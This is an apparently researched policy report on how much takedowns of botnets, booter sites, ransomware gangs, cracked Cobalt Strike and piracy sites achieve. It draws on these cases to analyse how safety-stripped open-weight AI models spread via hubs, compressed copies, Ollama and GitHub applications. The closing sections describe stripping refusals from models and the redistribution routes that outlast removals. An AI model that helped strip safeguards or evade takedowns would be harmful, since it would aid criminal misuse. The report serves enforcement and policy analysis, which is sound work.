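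American authorities and their foreign partners relied on court authorisation in the Gootloader operation of November 2026. They cleaned more than 100 servers, some of which hosted hacked websites that ran on WordPress, a common program for building sites. According to the Justice Department's *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026), the botnet's operators often tricked people into downloading the malware, used the infected computers to infect others, and sold access to some of them to ransomware gangs. Ransomware attacks involving Gootloader cost American victims about $28.8 million.

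The cleaned servers were a small fraction of the 25,000 or more computers that Gootloader had infected since 2018, though many may no longer have been infected by the time of the operation. The Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that collects data on infected machines, worked with internet providers and national response teams to find and warn the remaining victims. It is doing the same for Sality.

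A warrant covers only machines within the court's jurisdiction, and deleting malware from a hacked website does not necessarily fix the flaw that let the criminals in. But a warrant lets police remove malware without relying on the owner to notice, understand and act on a warning, which Conficker's victims often failed to do.

Sinkholing works only if the infected machine contacts its operator for orders, because defenders answer those requests in the operator's place. The requests also give defenders most of their list of victims. Removing a program under a warrant does not require this contact, but investigators must know which machine holds the program and be able to reach it. Defenders could redirect the requests of an AI agent that fetched its instructions over a network, but a model on its owner's laptop would make no such requests and would never appear in a sinkhole's records.

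## How long do the effects of a takedown last?

A takedown can have four effects, which last for different lengths of time. Downtime is the period when nobody can use the service, and it ends when the operator gets it working again. Lost customers are those who don't return after that. Displacement is the movement of customers or offenders to another service. Total harm is the amount of the crime that still happens, whoever commits it.

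Researchers have measured the effects of takedowns most thoroughly after seizures of websites that sell distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, the kind of traffic floods that the Aisuru botnet launched. Many of the sites returned within a day without most of their customers, but the number of attacks was back to normal within about six weeks.

### Attacks for hire

Booters are websites that sell DDoS attacks by subscription, starting at a few dollars a month. Police believe most customers are minors, who use the attacks to do things like knock opponents out of online games. An attack usually lasts five to ten minutes. In a common method, the booter sends small requests to badly configured servers, which researchers call reflectors, and gives the victim's address as the sender's, so the servers send their much larger replies to the victim.

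On December 14, 2022, the FBI seized 49 domains belonging to 48 booters, about half of those then operating. Police also arrested six people in the United States and one in Britain. On May 5, 2023, the authorities seized 13 more domains from 11 booters, nine of which they had hit in December. Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) meanwhile ran fake booters that let people register and then showed them a warning.

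Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) measured the results in *Assessing the Aftermath*. Some of them had helped the police prepare by testing and ranking booters every week. They also hosted the page that the seized domains led to, so they could log 20.7 million later requests for the old sites. They combined these logs with traffic estimates from the analytics company Similarweb, attack records from four sources, and messages from Telegram channels and a hacking forum.

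Of the 48 booters seized in December, 25 returned, half of them within 19 hours. All 11 seized in May returned, with a median return time of 42 hours. Most of the December returners kept their old name and changed only the domain ending, and some operators extended subscriptions to make up for the lost days. Although the May booters took longer to return, rebuilding had not necessarily become harder, because the median time between buying a new domain and having a working site fell from eight hours to two. The samples are too small for a reliable statistical test of that change. A booter that returns this quickly is online nearly all the time, even if police seize it every few months.

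The bigger success of the first wave was that 23 booters never came back. Two of their operators openly gave up and advertised their code or their services as programmers, and the rest left quietly. The second wave drove nobody out, perhaps because the less committed operators had already left.

These figures also show the booters' move away from American registrars. Those registrars had sold 88% of the domains seized in December but 69% of those seized in May, and the share from one of them, Namecheap, fell from 82% to 54%. The real shift may be larger, since American police mostly seize names that American firms control. In the first wave they left one booter to its local police because its domain and hosting were abroad.

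Customers were slower to return than the sites. The domains seized in December had drawn 20,000 to 25,000 visits a day, and two weeks later their replacements drew about 5,000. Vu and colleagues put the loss at 80–90%, though these rounded figures work out to 75–80%. The May seizures cut traffic to the replacements by another 70%, but it recovered within two weeks.

One reason is that customers had to find the new address. Operators posted it on Telegram, which not every customer followed, and a popular directory of booters had closed after the first wave. Three-quarters of the IP addresses that visited seized sites visited only one. Some automated customers kept sending requests to seized sites. One was still requesting three-hour attacks on the same few victims months after police had taken over the site.

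A website that sells access to a safety-stripped model could lose customers in the same way.

### Fewer visitors, but not fewer attacks

To estimate total harm, Vu and colleagues compared weekly attack counts before and after the first wave. Hopscotch and AmpPot are networks of decoy servers that look like reflectors and record attempts to misuse them. NETSCOUT, a security company, collects alerts from its customers' networks. Attacks through reflectors use an internet protocol called UDP, which booters use more than TCP, another protocol.

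| Source | Attacks a week before | Attacks a week after | Raw fall | Estimated effect of the first wave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch | 45,000 | 25,000 | 44% | 39% |
| AmpPot | 80,000 | 40,000 | 50% | 43% |
| NETSCOUT, UDP attacks | 100,000 | 70,000 | 30% | 16% |
| NETSCOUT, TCP attacks | 300,000 | 240,000 | 20% | Not significant |
| Booters' own counters | 55 million | 45 million | 18% | 13% |

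Vu and colleagues summarise the fall as 20–40%. The last column comes from their regression, which estimates how far attacks fell below the level expected from the trend and the season. Hopscotch's coefficient, for example, is −0.499, and e<sup>−0.499</sup> is 0.61, so attacks ran at about 61% of the expected level. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval for the fall of 3% to 62%.

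The fall in attacks lasted about six weeks at most. By February 2023 Hopscotch was recording more attacks than before the seizures. After the May wave, none of the sources showed a significant change.

Even the fall in attacks after the December 2022 takedown may have been partly seasonal. Attacks often dip around Christmas, and the same regression gives a fall of 37% in the Hopscotch data for Christmas 2021, when there was no comparable takedown. The UDP attacks recorded by NETSCOUT also fell slightly more that Christmas than after the 2022 seizures. Vu and colleagues still think the takedown contributed, because all four sources showed a significant drop in 2022 and only two did in 2021, but they treat the measured fall as an upper limit on its effect.

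The attacks probably recovered because other booters supplied them. Two booters that accounted for more than half of all self-reported attacks survived both waves, and small new ones appeared. This looks like displacement, but Vu and colleagues could not check whether the new booters were serving the old ones' customers, because the attack records do not show who ordered an attack. They also could not separate the effects of the seizures, the arrests and the fake sites, which all came at about the same time.

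### The 2018 seizures and the British adverts

The FBI had tried the same thing in December 2018, when it seized the domains of 15 booters. An earlier study by four of Vu's co-authors found that attacks fell for a few weeks and then recovered. One large booter took over much of the lost business that time, whereas in 2022 the recovery came from small newcomers.

Kopp, Santanna and colleagues (2019), in *DDoS Hide & Seek*, were less sure that victims had benefited at all. They bought attacks from four booters and aimed them at their own network to learn what booter traffic looks like. Then they looked for that traffic at two internet providers and an exchange where networks connect.

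Traffic to reflectors fell sharply after the seizures. At the exchange, packets sent to one common type of reflector fell to about a quarter of their earlier level. But neither the traffic from reflectors to victims nor the number of victims fell significantly. Some of the traffic that disappeared may have been booters scanning for usable servers, which Kopp and colleagues could not tell apart from attacks. They point out that the reflectors stayed online for anyone else to use. They counted only victims of attacks above one gigabit per second from more than ten reflectors, so they could have missed a fall in smaller attacks.

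One of the seized booters was back among the million most visited websites three days later. Its operator had registered the replacement domain six months before the seizure and left it unused. Customers could log in with their old accounts.

A cheaper measure, advertising, worked for longer. From December 2017 to June 2018 the NCA bought Google adverts warning people in Britain who searched for DDoS services that the attacks were illegal. The campaign cost a few thousand pounds, according to Vu and colleagues. Attacks on British targets stayed flat for those six months while attacks on other countries kept rising. The effect disappeared soon after the adverts stopped, and similar campaigns elsewhere in Europe had mixed results.

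The adverts took no booter offline, but they apparently reduced demand, perhaps by reaching people before they had bought anything. The measure of demand is indirect, however, because it counts attacks on British targets rather than attacks ordered by British customers. It works only if many customers attack people in their own country, which is plausible for quarrels between gamers or schoolmates.

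### Spam after twelve botnet takedowns

The effects of botnet takedowns are harder to judge because police often act against only one of several botnets that send the same kind of spam. A fault in the data can also easily look like a success. After Microsoft cut off the Waledac botnet, an analyst on one of the company's blogs noticed that spam from another botnet, Rustock, had dropped too, which suggested a link between them. In an update to the post, *What do my stats say on Waledac’s takedown?* (2010), the analyst traced the drop to a faulty script and concluded that the takedown did not seem to have had much impact.

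In *Analyzing and Modeling Longitudinal Security Data*, Edwards, Hofmeyr and colleagues studied 12 takedowns between 2008 and 2013. They used a spam trap, an internet domain whose email addresses had never been published or used, so any message it received was spam. It received 127 billion messages over a decade. For each of 260 internet providers, they calculated the share of customers' connections that sent spam in a given week, which they call "wickedness".

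Spam varies widely even without takedowns. One Pakistani provider's share rose more than 800-fold in one week in 2011. So Edwards and colleagues built a model that predicts each week's share from the previous week's, the country's wealth and the provider's place in the network. They added a coefficient, β, for the week of each takedown and each of the six weeks after it. The total effect, relative to what the model would otherwise predict, is e raised to the sum of those coefficients, minus one. If β is −0.2 in the first week, spam falls by 18%. If the later coefficients add up to +0.3, the sum is +0.1 and spam ends up about 11% higher.

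| Takedown | Date | Method | First week | After six weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McColo | November 2008 | Communications cut | −17.4% | +44.6% |
| Mariposa | December 2009 | Takeover of command servers | +35.8% | +34.8% |
| Waledac | March 2010 | Communications cut | Not significant | −3.5% |
| Spamit.com | October 2010 | Voluntary closure | Not significant | +6.1% |
| Bredolab* | October 2010 | Physical seizure and arrest | −11.8% | −17.2% |
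| Rustock | March 2011 | Physical seizure | −20.2% | −13.9% |
| Coreflood* | April 2011 | Communications cut | −7.3% | +13.8% |
| Kelihos | September 2011 | Communications cut | +6.4% | +31.6% |
| Kelihos variant | April 2012 | Communications cut | Not significant | +30.1% |
| Hermes-Carberp | June 2012 | Arrest | +21.4% | +9.0% |
| Grum* | July 2012 | Communications cut | −11.3% | +49.4% |
| Virut | January 2013 | Communications cut | −21.7% | +113.8% |

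*The figures also include effects of the takedown in the row above, which came only a few weeks earlier.

Six of the 12 takedowns reduced spam in the first week, but only three showed a reduction after six weeks. Edwards and colleagues found no significant effect of any takedown beyond six weeks. The two largest lasting reductions, Bredolab and Rustock, both followed the physical seizure of servers. This is consistent with seizures having the longest effects, but two cases are too few to show that seizing the servers was the reason.

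The increases need even more caution. Spam doubled after the Virut takedown, but a takedown would not obviously cause that, and other events in those weeks could have caused the rise. From mid-2012 the spam trap's figures also stopped matching those of Spamhaus, so the results for Grum and Virut are among the least reliable.

The state of one botnet is a poor measure of total harm, as Grum shows. In eWEEK's *grum botnet shutdown sharply cuts spam levels but for how long*, a researcher at the security company FireEye who helped shut down Grum's servers in July 2012 expected the result to last, because the infected machines had no way to find new servers. In the same article, a data specialist at McAfee said that spam usually recovered four to six weeks after a takedown. Both could have been right if Grum stayed offline and other botnets sent the spam.

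The effects also differed by place. Six weeks after the Grum takedown, spam had fallen in South America but risen in most other regions. The Bredolab operation reduced spam worldwide, but spam nearly doubled in the Czech Republic. Edwards and colleagues suggest that criminals who lose machines in one region may look for new ones elsewhere. Their data could not confirm this, because the trap records which machines sent spam but not who controlled them.

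In *Marked for Disruption* (2021), Ife, Shen and colleagues instead followed particular families of malware, using download records from 12 million users of Symantec's security software. They studied three operations that police had targeted in late 2015 and found both displacement and defiance, in which criminals carried on despite the takedown. This method also has gaps. Police in Moscow had arrested operators of a banking malware called Dyre, but the records contained almost no Dyre downloads, so Ife and colleagues had to study Upatre, the program that installed it.

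### Emotet and LockBit

Emotet was a botnet that spread through infected email attachments. Its operators sold access to the infected machines to other criminals, including ransomware gangs. In January 2021 police from eight countries took control of its servers, and the infected machines began connecting to police servers instead. The police then sent out an update that made the malware uninstall itself in April, so Emotet's victims, unlike Conficker's, did not have to clean their own machines.

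Emotet returned in November 2021, when criminals installed a new version on machines that another botnet, TrickBot, had already infected. It had been down for about ten months, far longer than any booter that came back. The old network never returned, but the name, the malware's design and presumably some of the people did. While Emotet was down, ransomware gangs could buy access to victims from other botnets.

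LockBit was the largest ransomware operation of its time. It leased its software to affiliates, who broke into victims' networks and shared the ransoms with it. If a victim refused to pay, LockBit named it on a public "leak site" and published the stolen data. In 2023 LockBit accounted for 25% of all victims listed on such sites, about twice the share of its nearest rival, according to Computer Weekly's *A landscape forever altered?* (2025).

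On February 19, 2024, the NCA and its partners seized LockBit's leak site and servers in Operation Cronos. The NCA said it had also taken cryptocurrency and the keys to unlock victims' files, according to the consultancy S-RM (2025). Blackpoint Cyber's *The LockBit takedown is a victory, but it may be fleeting* includes the ransomware's source code among the items taken and reports two arrests, in Poland and Ukraine. The police then used the leak site to publish information about the gang, according to Trend Micro's *Unveiling the Fallout*. Later in 2024, the authorities named the gang's leader as Dmitry Khoroshev, a Russian.

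LockBit was back online within a week, but many of its affiliates, who were in effect its customers, moved to other gangs or worked alone. Their loss was more serious than the downtime. Paul Foster, head of the NCA's cybercrime unit, told Computer Weekly a year later that Britain had seen no known LockBit attack for more than four months. Foster's agency led the operation and had reason to present it well, but Greg Linares, an analyst at the security company Huntress, agreed that it had damaged the gang's credibility. Linares also said that LockBit was still attacking hospitals and government bodies and had begun using a new version of its software. The group released another version in September 2025, which suggests that some criminals still saw value in the name.

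Foster had not expected to remove LockBit completely, because its old code would stay in circulation and anyone could adopt the brand. Copied AI models stay in circulation in the same way, as do the cracked copies of the security tool Cobalt Strike that criminals share.

Foster judged that ransomware as a whole had "plateaued, but not decreased", after a period of rapid growth. Leak sites listed 61% more victims in December 2024 than a year before, and 80% more in January 2025. More gangs were also operating, which fits with the scattering of LockBit's affiliates. But these counts are a poor measure of total harm because gangs list the victims who refuse to pay. If more victims refuse, the lists grow even when the number of attacks doesn't.

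Meurs, Hoheisel and colleagues used the same kind of lists in *What To Do Against Ransomware?* to study 134 gangs and 12,250 victims up to March 2024. They found 29 police or government actions, including arrests, sanctions and the release of tools that unlock victims' files. In 12 of these cases, the gang had stopped or changed its name before the authorities acted. In the other 17 cases, eight gangs carried on, seven stopped and two changed their names.

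Seven out of 17 is a good result if all seven would otherwise have continued, but gangs also stop for their own reasons. Meurs and colleagues cite an estimate that the average ransomware strain was active for only 70 days in 2022. Their statistical test compared the seven with zero, as if no gang would have stopped without police action. They found little sign of gangs continuing under new names, though they would not have detected a gang that hid its change of name well.

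Gangs that carry on may do so on a smaller scale, according to doctoral research that Meurs did while working alongside Dutch police, described in Computer Weekly's *Dutch police disrupt half of ransomware operations, finds embedded PHD student*. The evidence in the earlier paper is weaker, since the difference in victim numbers before and after police action was not statistically significant across nine comparisons. The gang Cl0p listed 66 victims before arrests in 2021 and 464 afterwards. LockBit listed 1,574 before Operation Cronos and 19 after it, but the data end two weeks after the seizure.

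### Servers and reputations

*Assessing the Impact of Ransomware Interventions and Countermeasures*, by Smeets, MacColl and colleagues, proposes four criteria for judging an operation against ransomware: severity (how badly it hurts the target), scope (how much it reaches), longevity and reversibility (how long the damage lasts and whether the criminals can undo it), and signalling value (the message it sends to other criminals and the public). The paper also separates effects on one gang from effects on the whole criminal market, and warns against treating publicity as impact.

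Emotet and LockBit, two of the cases that illustrate the framework, look different on these measures. The Emotet operation was severe and hard to reverse, since police removed the malware from victims' machines. The seizure of LockBit's servers was easy to reverse, but the operation sent a strong signal because police humiliated the gang on its own website. Neither operation clearly reduced ransomware overall. The framework does not supply the missing measurements, but it helps an evaluator avoid counting a short outage or a press conference as a lasting success.

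The strongest case for operations like Cronos is that a gang can replace servers more easily than it can rebuild trust. A ransomware victim pays only if the gang seems likely to return the files. Affiliates need to believe that the gang will pay them and keep their identities secret. *Measuring Offensive Cyber Effects with Brand Monitoring* (2026), from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, argues that police should therefore target the gang's brand. Removing a few members may achieve little because members come and go, but they all rely on the name.

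The article suggests measuring the damage in three stages. Analysts would first look for signs of shock in the gang's own chat groups, such as a sudden drop in activity. They would then look for members who blame each other or leave. Finally, they would check whether victims and other gangs still trust the gang's name, for instance by tracking ransom payments. The proposal draws on Cronos but is not a test of it. Payment figures are also unreliable, according to the article, because they depend on victims reporting what they paid.

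LockBit's first year after Cronos supports the argument, because its servers were back in a week but it did not regain most of its reputation. The booters also support it, since their sites returned in a day or two but their visitors stayed away for months. On the hacking forum, members who five years earlier had mostly dismissed the British police as unskilled were now more likely to mention the risk of arrest. It is unclear how much the damaged reputation contributed in either case, because police were also making arrests and seizing equipment. A customer who no longer trusts one seller can still buy from another, which is probably why attacks recovered while the old booters did not.

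A website that sells access to a harmful model would need the same kind of trust from its customers, because they would have to give it their payment details and a record of everything they typed. If police seized one such site, customers of the others could become nervous.

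## What has worked against software that criminals already hold?

Police could seize LockBit's servers but not the copies of its code that criminals already had. Defenders have faced the same problem with a cracked security tool, malware whose source code became public, and pirated films and music. These are the closest precedents for a copied AI model, because every copy of such a file works as well as the original.

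### Cracked copies of Cobalt Strike

Cobalt Strike is a commercial program that security teams use to test an organisation's defences by imitating an attack. A tester who has got into a network installs a small program, called a beacon, on one of its computers. The beacon contacts a server the tester controls, and through it the tester can explore the network. Fortra, the security company that owns Cobalt Strike, vets its customers, but criminals use cracked copies, which are old versions altered to run without a valid licence. Ransomware gangs, including Conti and LockBit, have relied on them. Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* links cracked copies to more than 68 ransomware attacks on healthcare organisations in over 19 countries.

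On March 31, 2023, a federal court in New York allowed Microsoft, Fortra and Health-ISAC, a threat-sharing group for healthcare organisations, to disrupt the servers behind cracked copies of Fortra's Cobalt Strike. Their claims rested partly on copyright. The partners look for servers running cracked copies and notify the hosting provider, which takes the server offline so that the beacons on victims' computers have nothing to contact. If the criminals used a domain name under American jurisdiction, the partners can also seize it and redirect its traffic to a server they control. Fortra also asks file-sharing and social media sites to remove cracked copies, and it has changed newer versions so that the old cracking methods fail.

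Cracked copies are often recognisable by a number in each beacon, which researchers believe corresponds to the buyer's licence. *2025 State of the Internet* (2025), by the internet-scanning company Censys, found certain numbers, such as 987654321, on more than 100 servers each. Numbers that widespread often come from cracking or tampering.

Police joined the effort through Operation Morpheus, which Britain's National Crime Agency led. Between June 24 and 28, 2024, police reported 690 IP addresses to service providers, and 593 of them (86%) were offline by the end of the week, according to Fortra's *Europol Coordinates Global Action Against Criminal Abuse of Cobalt Strike* (2024). The National Crime Agency said the addresses belonged to 129 providers in 27 countries.

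In early 2025 Fortra reported that the partners had seized more than 200 domains in two years. The average time between finding a server and getting it taken down had fallen to less than a week in the United States and less than two weeks worldwide. Bob Erdman, a Fortra executive, told Cybersecurity Dive that the speed came largely from automating the work of finding servers, checking them and notifying hosts. Fortra also said that the number of unauthorised copies "observed in the wild" had fallen by 80%.

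Investigators can observe a copy only while somebody runs it on a server that they can find from the internet, so the 80% fall doesn't measure how many criminals have the file. Fortra also has a commercial interest in the result, and its announcement doesn't include the underlying counts or the method.

### What other companies counted

Spamhaus, a blocklist publisher, counts the botnet command servers it finds in each half-year and sorts them by the software they run. Sliver and Havoc, the other tools in the table, are free security-testing programs that criminals also use.

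| Half-year | Cobalt Strike | Sliver | Havoc | All command servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jul–Dec 2023 | 5,628 | 800 | 140 | 15,226 |
| Jan–Jun 2024 | 3,348 | 665 | 163 | 14,248 |
| Jul–Dec 2024 | 3,737 | 495 | 192 | 13,720 |
| Jan–Jun 2025 | 4,107 | 1,177 | 458 | 17,258 |
| Jul–Dec 2025 | 3,451 | 1,904 | 515 | 21,425 |
| Jan–Jun 2026 | 1,110 | 3,008 | 357 | 14,952 |

When Fortra announced its 80% fall, Spamhaus's count was down by only a third from late 2023. Spamhaus's figures start some months after the court order, so they may miss an early drop. But Recorded Future's *2024 Malicious Infrastructure Report* (2025) shows a 65% rise in detections of Cobalt Strike servers in 2024. Part of that rise may be because the threat-intelligence company greatly expanded its tracking that year.

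The police operation had little visible effect on Spamhaus's figures. Spamhaus's *Botnet Threat Update Jan* (2024) reported a 41% fall in Cobalt Strike servers for the half-year ending with Operation Morpheus, but the operation began on June 24, so nearly all of that fall came before it. Spamhaus's *Botnet Threat Update Jul* (2025) recorded a 12% rise in the six months after the operation. The 593 addresses were about as many as Spamhaus had been finding each month.

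Fortra and Spamhaus could both be right if they were counting different things. Spamhaus adds up the servers it finds over six months, while Fortra may have counted how many were online at one time. If hosts remove servers faster, criminals have to replace them more often, so the six-month total can rise even as the number online on any day falls. Censys found that in April 2025 a Cobalt Strike server stayed up for 11 days on average, and half were gone within five. With an 11-day average, the 4,107 servers that Spamhaus found in the first half of 2025 would mean about 250 online at once. If each had lasted 30 days, there would have been almost 700. Censys watched for only 30 days, so its average is too low. Some servers also disappear because their operators abandon them rather than because hosts remove them.

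A single operator can also distort any count of addresses. In December 2025 Censys saw Cobalt Strike on as many as 407 addresses a day on one network, then almost none a week later. Censys' *Recap of a Suspicious Surge in Cobalt Strike* concludes that probably only three or four physical servers were behind those addresses.

The clearest fall came in the first half of 2026, when the number of Cobalt Strike servers fell by 68%, according to Spamhaus' *Botnet Threat Update Jan* (2026). That put it 80% below its level in late 2023. Spamhaus did not say whether the cause was disruption, a change in criminals' tactics or both.

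Criminals had other tools to choose from. Spamhaus' *Botnet Threat Update Jan* (2025) showed Sliver and Havoc each more than doubling in the first half of 2025, and a year later Sliver had overtaken Cobalt Strike. Since late 2023, Sliver's growth has offset about half of Cobalt Strike's decline. Recorded Future thought the attention on Cobalt Strike had probably helped both Sliver and Brute Ratel, a commercial rival that criminals had cracked in 2022. The counts cannot show whether the same criminals switched tools. The two companies also disagree about how common Sliver is. Recorded Future's *2025 Year in Review* (2026) ranked it below fifth among such tools in 2025 and still found Cobalt Strike on more than half of the servers running them.

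A campaign like Fortra's would be harder to run against Sliver. Anyone may download it, so there are no cracked copies to look for, and no company loses sales when criminals use it. The number of command servers of all kinds was almost the same in early 2026 as in late 2023.

The campaign has probably made cracked Cobalt Strike harder to use, since its servers disappear quickly and there are now far fewer of them. But it has not made the software scarce. Recorded Future still lists the availability of the leaked source code as one reason criminals use it.

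### The Zeus and Mirai leaks

Criminals who get a program's leaked source code, its human-readable version, can run the program, change it, add features and sell the result as their own.

Zeus was a program that stole online banking passwords. Its author sold it to other criminals as a kit, usually for thousands of dollars, until the source code leaked in May 2011 and anyone could get it for free. Within a year criminals were selling two descendants, Ice IX and Citadel. Citadel's developers offered customer support and added features on request. In June 2013 Microsoft and the FBI disrupted more than 1,400 Citadel botnets, which they blamed for over $500 million in losses. Other descendants of Zeus kept appearing, including KINS that year and Panda in 2016.

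GameOver Zeus came from Zeus's original author, who kept its code within a small group. After defenders broke up the group's network in 2014, criminals tried to rebuild it, but it never regained its former size. By contrast, anyone who downloaded the leaked Zeus code could start again after a takedown. This one comparison cannot prove that secrecy made the difference, and the 2014 operation was also unusually thorough.

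Mirai infected cameras, routers and video recorders by trying about 60 common factory-set usernames and passwords. Its creators posted the source code on a hacking forum in September 2016, a few weeks after they began using it. In October other criminals used Mirai to attack Dyn, a company that answered domain-name lookups for many large websites, making Twitter, Netflix and others unreachable for hours. Antonakakis, April and colleagues (2017) estimated in *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* that Mirai infected about 600,000 devices at its peak. They also found 33 groups of command servers that shared no equipment, which suggests many separate operators.

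Police identified Mirai's three authors, who pleaded guilty in 2017. Their convictions did not stop people who had already downloaded the code from using it. In the first half of 2026, nearly ten years after the code leaked, Spamhaus still identified 254 Mirai command servers.

### What the March 2026 takedown removed

On March 19, 2026, American, Canadian and German authorities acted against four botnets. The oldest, Aisuru, was descended from Mirai, as the journalist Brian Krebs reported in October 2025. According to his site, Krebs on Security (2026), Aisuru's operators used it that same month to start Kimwolf, a variant that could reach devices that a home router would normally shield from the internet. On January 2, 2026, the security company Synthient published the weakness that let Kimwolf do this. Kimwolf's spread slowed somewhat, but several other botnets copied the method and competed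 for the same devices.

American investigators seized the botnets' domains and servers, while Canadian and German police targeted the alleged operators. Akamai (2026), one of the companies that helped, says the operation also shut down related services that sold attacks. According to the Justice Department, the four botnets had issued more than 316,000 attack commands, nearly two-thirds of them through Aisuru, and some attacks had reached about 30 trillion bits per second.

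The takedown did not repair the devices. In SC Media's *US, Canada and Germany take down four large DDoS botnets* (2026), Steven Swift of the security company Suzu Labs said that the operators could no longer send orders to the devices but that other criminals would take over many of them. Aisuru had grown that way in 2025, when it captured devices that an FBI operation had freed. The takedown also left the Mirai code and Kimwolf's way of spreading available to anyone who wanted to build another botnet.

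It is too early to say how much effect the seizures had. Spamhaus' *Botnet Threat Update Jul* (2026) counted 1,023 Aisuru command servers in the second half of 2025, and its next update counted 594, a fall of 42%. But the number of command servers of all kinds fell by 30% over the same period. The later count also includes the 11 weeks before the seizures, so many of the 594 may have been found before they took place.

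### Blocking pirate sites

Film and music companies have long dealt with copied files, and economists have measured the results more carefully than security companies have measured the results of their own work. British courts can order internet providers to block their customers' access to a site. The site stays online, and customers can get around the block with a virtual private network (VPN), which sends their traffic through a computer elsewhere.

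Danaher, Hersh and colleagues (2020) studied three rounds of British website blocks in *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior*. They used browsing records from a panel of internet users to compare people who had often visited the blocked sites with people who had rarely or never visited them.

In May 2012 providers blocked one site, The Pirate Bay, then the best-known source of pirated files. Its users visited other pirate sites and VPN sites more, but did not turn to legal services. In late 2013 providers blocked 19 major sites, and an earlier version of the study estimated that this increased the use of paid streaming services such as Netflix by 12%. In November 2014 they blocked 53 more, and affected users increased their use of legal subscription services by 7–12%.

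The 2014 round also reduced piracy itself. *Website Blocking Revisited* (Danaher, Smith and Telang, 2016) estimated that visits to the 53 sites fell by 90% and that people who had used them pirated 22% less overall, with no increase in visits to unblocked pirate sites. Both estimates assume that heavy and light pirates would have changed their habits in the same way without the blocks. That is open to doubt because paid streaming was growing quickly in Britain at the time.

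The most likely explanation for the difference between 2012 and 2014 is convenience. A user who loses one site can find another in seconds, but when dozens disappear together, the search takes longer and a cheap subscription becomes more attractive. Most takedowns of a single site fail because users simply move to other sites. *Catch Me If You Can* (Aguiar, Claussen and Peukert, 2018) examines the closure in June 2011 of kino.to, then Germany's most popular site for pirated video. Piracy fell sharply but soon recovered as several competing sites replaced kino.to, and few users moved to licensed services. The next enforcement action would be more expensive because it would have to target several sites instead of one.

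The closure of Megaupload in January 2012 had a larger commercial effect, although it too involved a single company. Danaher and Smith (2014), in *Gone in 60 Seconds*, compared countries where Megaupload had been popular with countries where it had not, and estimated that the closure raised film studios' revenue from digital sales and rentals by 6.5–8.5%. Megaupload stored the films on its own servers, so closing it removed a huge collection at once, whereas The Pirate Bay only helped users find one another's copies. That difference may explain some of the gap between the results, though the studies measured different things.

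For music, the best evidence comes from measures aimed at listeners. In 2009 France adopted a law under which people who repeatedly shared pirated files would receive warnings and could eventually lose their internet access. Danaher, Smith and colleagues (2014) found that French iTunes sales rose by 22.5% for songs and 25% for albums, relative to sales in other European countries. The rise began as the public learned of the law, before anyone had received a warning. Like the British adverts against attacks for hire, the law targeted demand. A 2009 Swedish law that made it easier to identify people who shared files had a shorter effect. Adermon and Liang (2014) found that internet traffic fell by 16% and music sales rose in the first six months. The deterrent then weakened, perhaps because few cases reached court.

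### How often the user has to come back

None of these campaigns took files away from people who already had them. Cobalt Strike's decline, the interruption of Aisuru and the fall in British piracy all came from targeting something else that users needed, either a server that others could see or an easy place to get the next film.

Cutting off something people need works better the more often they need it. Criminals who use Cobalt Strike need a new server every week or two, and people who pirate films soon want another film, so defenders get repeated chances to interfere. Someone who has downloaded a safety-stripped model can use it on their own computer for months and needs a source again only when a better model appears. Blocking model sources would therefore mostly affect people who don't yet have such a model and those who want a newer one.

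The piracy results also depended on what users could turn to instead. A film fan whose piracy site was blocked could pay for Netflix and watch much the same films, and a criminal who gave up Cobalt Strike could use Sliver. Someone who wants help that ordinary AI services refuse to give would most likely replace a blocked model with another stripped one. The British blocks raised legal use only when they covered many sites at once, and a campaign against stripped models would probably need to be at least as broad to reduce their use.

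## How do modified models spread, and what has removing them achieved?

A safety-stripped model usually passes between several people before someone uses it to do harm. Suppose a company publishes an open-weight model that refuses to write malware. A producer downloads it, removes the refusals by retraining it or editing its weights, and uploads the result to a hub. The file may be too large for a home computer, so a redistributor compresses it and publishes smaller versions. Someone lists one of those in a registry such as Ollama's library, where anyone can install it with a single command. A programmer then builds an application on it, perhaps a chatbot or a hacking tool, without needing to know how the producer removed the safeguards.

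Each of these people may keep a copy, often on a different website. If the hub deletes the producer's upload, the redistributor's version stays online and the application still works.

### Many producers, few large redistributors

The most detailed map of this path is *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), published in September by 10a Labs, a company that researches AI threats. Its researchers searched Hugging Face for 55 terms, some in Chinese or Japanese, that suggest missing safeguards, and collected everything that 15 known producers had published. This gave them 17,727 repositories, the pages where a hub stores a model's files. The language model GPT-5 sorted them and rejected 30% as irrelevant.

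The other 12,360 repositories dated from January 2024 to early March 2026. They included 3,471 original safety-stripped models and 8,164 compressed copies. The rest were 547 blends of several models and 178 datasets that GPT-5 classed as malicious.

GPT-5 sorted the repositories in a single pass, and 10a Labs did not check a sample by hand, so the error rate of the sorting is unknown. The totals count repositories, and several repositories can hold the same model. They also leave out private repositories and other hubs, such as China's ModelScope.

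At least 1,055 accounts produced originals, and 61% of those accounts produced only one. Redistribution was far more concentrated. At least 1,011 accounts published compressed copies, but three of them published 52% of the total. The largest, with 2,905 copies, describes itself as a team and takes public requests for models to compress. Another converts models of all kinds in bulk, and 364 of its more than 26,000 conversions are stripped models. 10a Labs saw no sign that producers and redistributors coordinate. Redistributors take what producers make public. They republished one stripped model 73 times, although a company had commissioned it for its own paid service.

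10a Labs searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and found 1,643 applications that use or recommend a stripped model. It classed 411 of them (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning they were designed for purposes such as hacking, fraud or writing malware. The other 75% could be used for both harmful and legitimate purposes. Chatbots made up 37% of all the applications and cybersecurity tools 16%.

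These applications are better evidence of what programmers intended than of how much harm resulted. GitHub users had given them a total of about 11,600 stars, which work like bookmarks. The average was seven each, so most of the applications probably have few users. But some reach people who would never install a model themselves, since 110 of them mention the messaging service Telegram, where a stripped model can run as a chatbot.

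The applications use a small part of the available stripped models. One family powers 30% of them, mainly because Ollama's library offers it as a one-command install, according to 10a Labs. The instructions for 43% of the applications mention Ollama, while 14% mention a direct download from Hugging Face. New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. That growth began months before a new tool sped up the production of stripped models, so 10a Labs attributes it to easier installation rather than a larger supply. The timing fits that explanation, but AI coding tools were also making applications easier to write in 2025, which could explain some of the growth.

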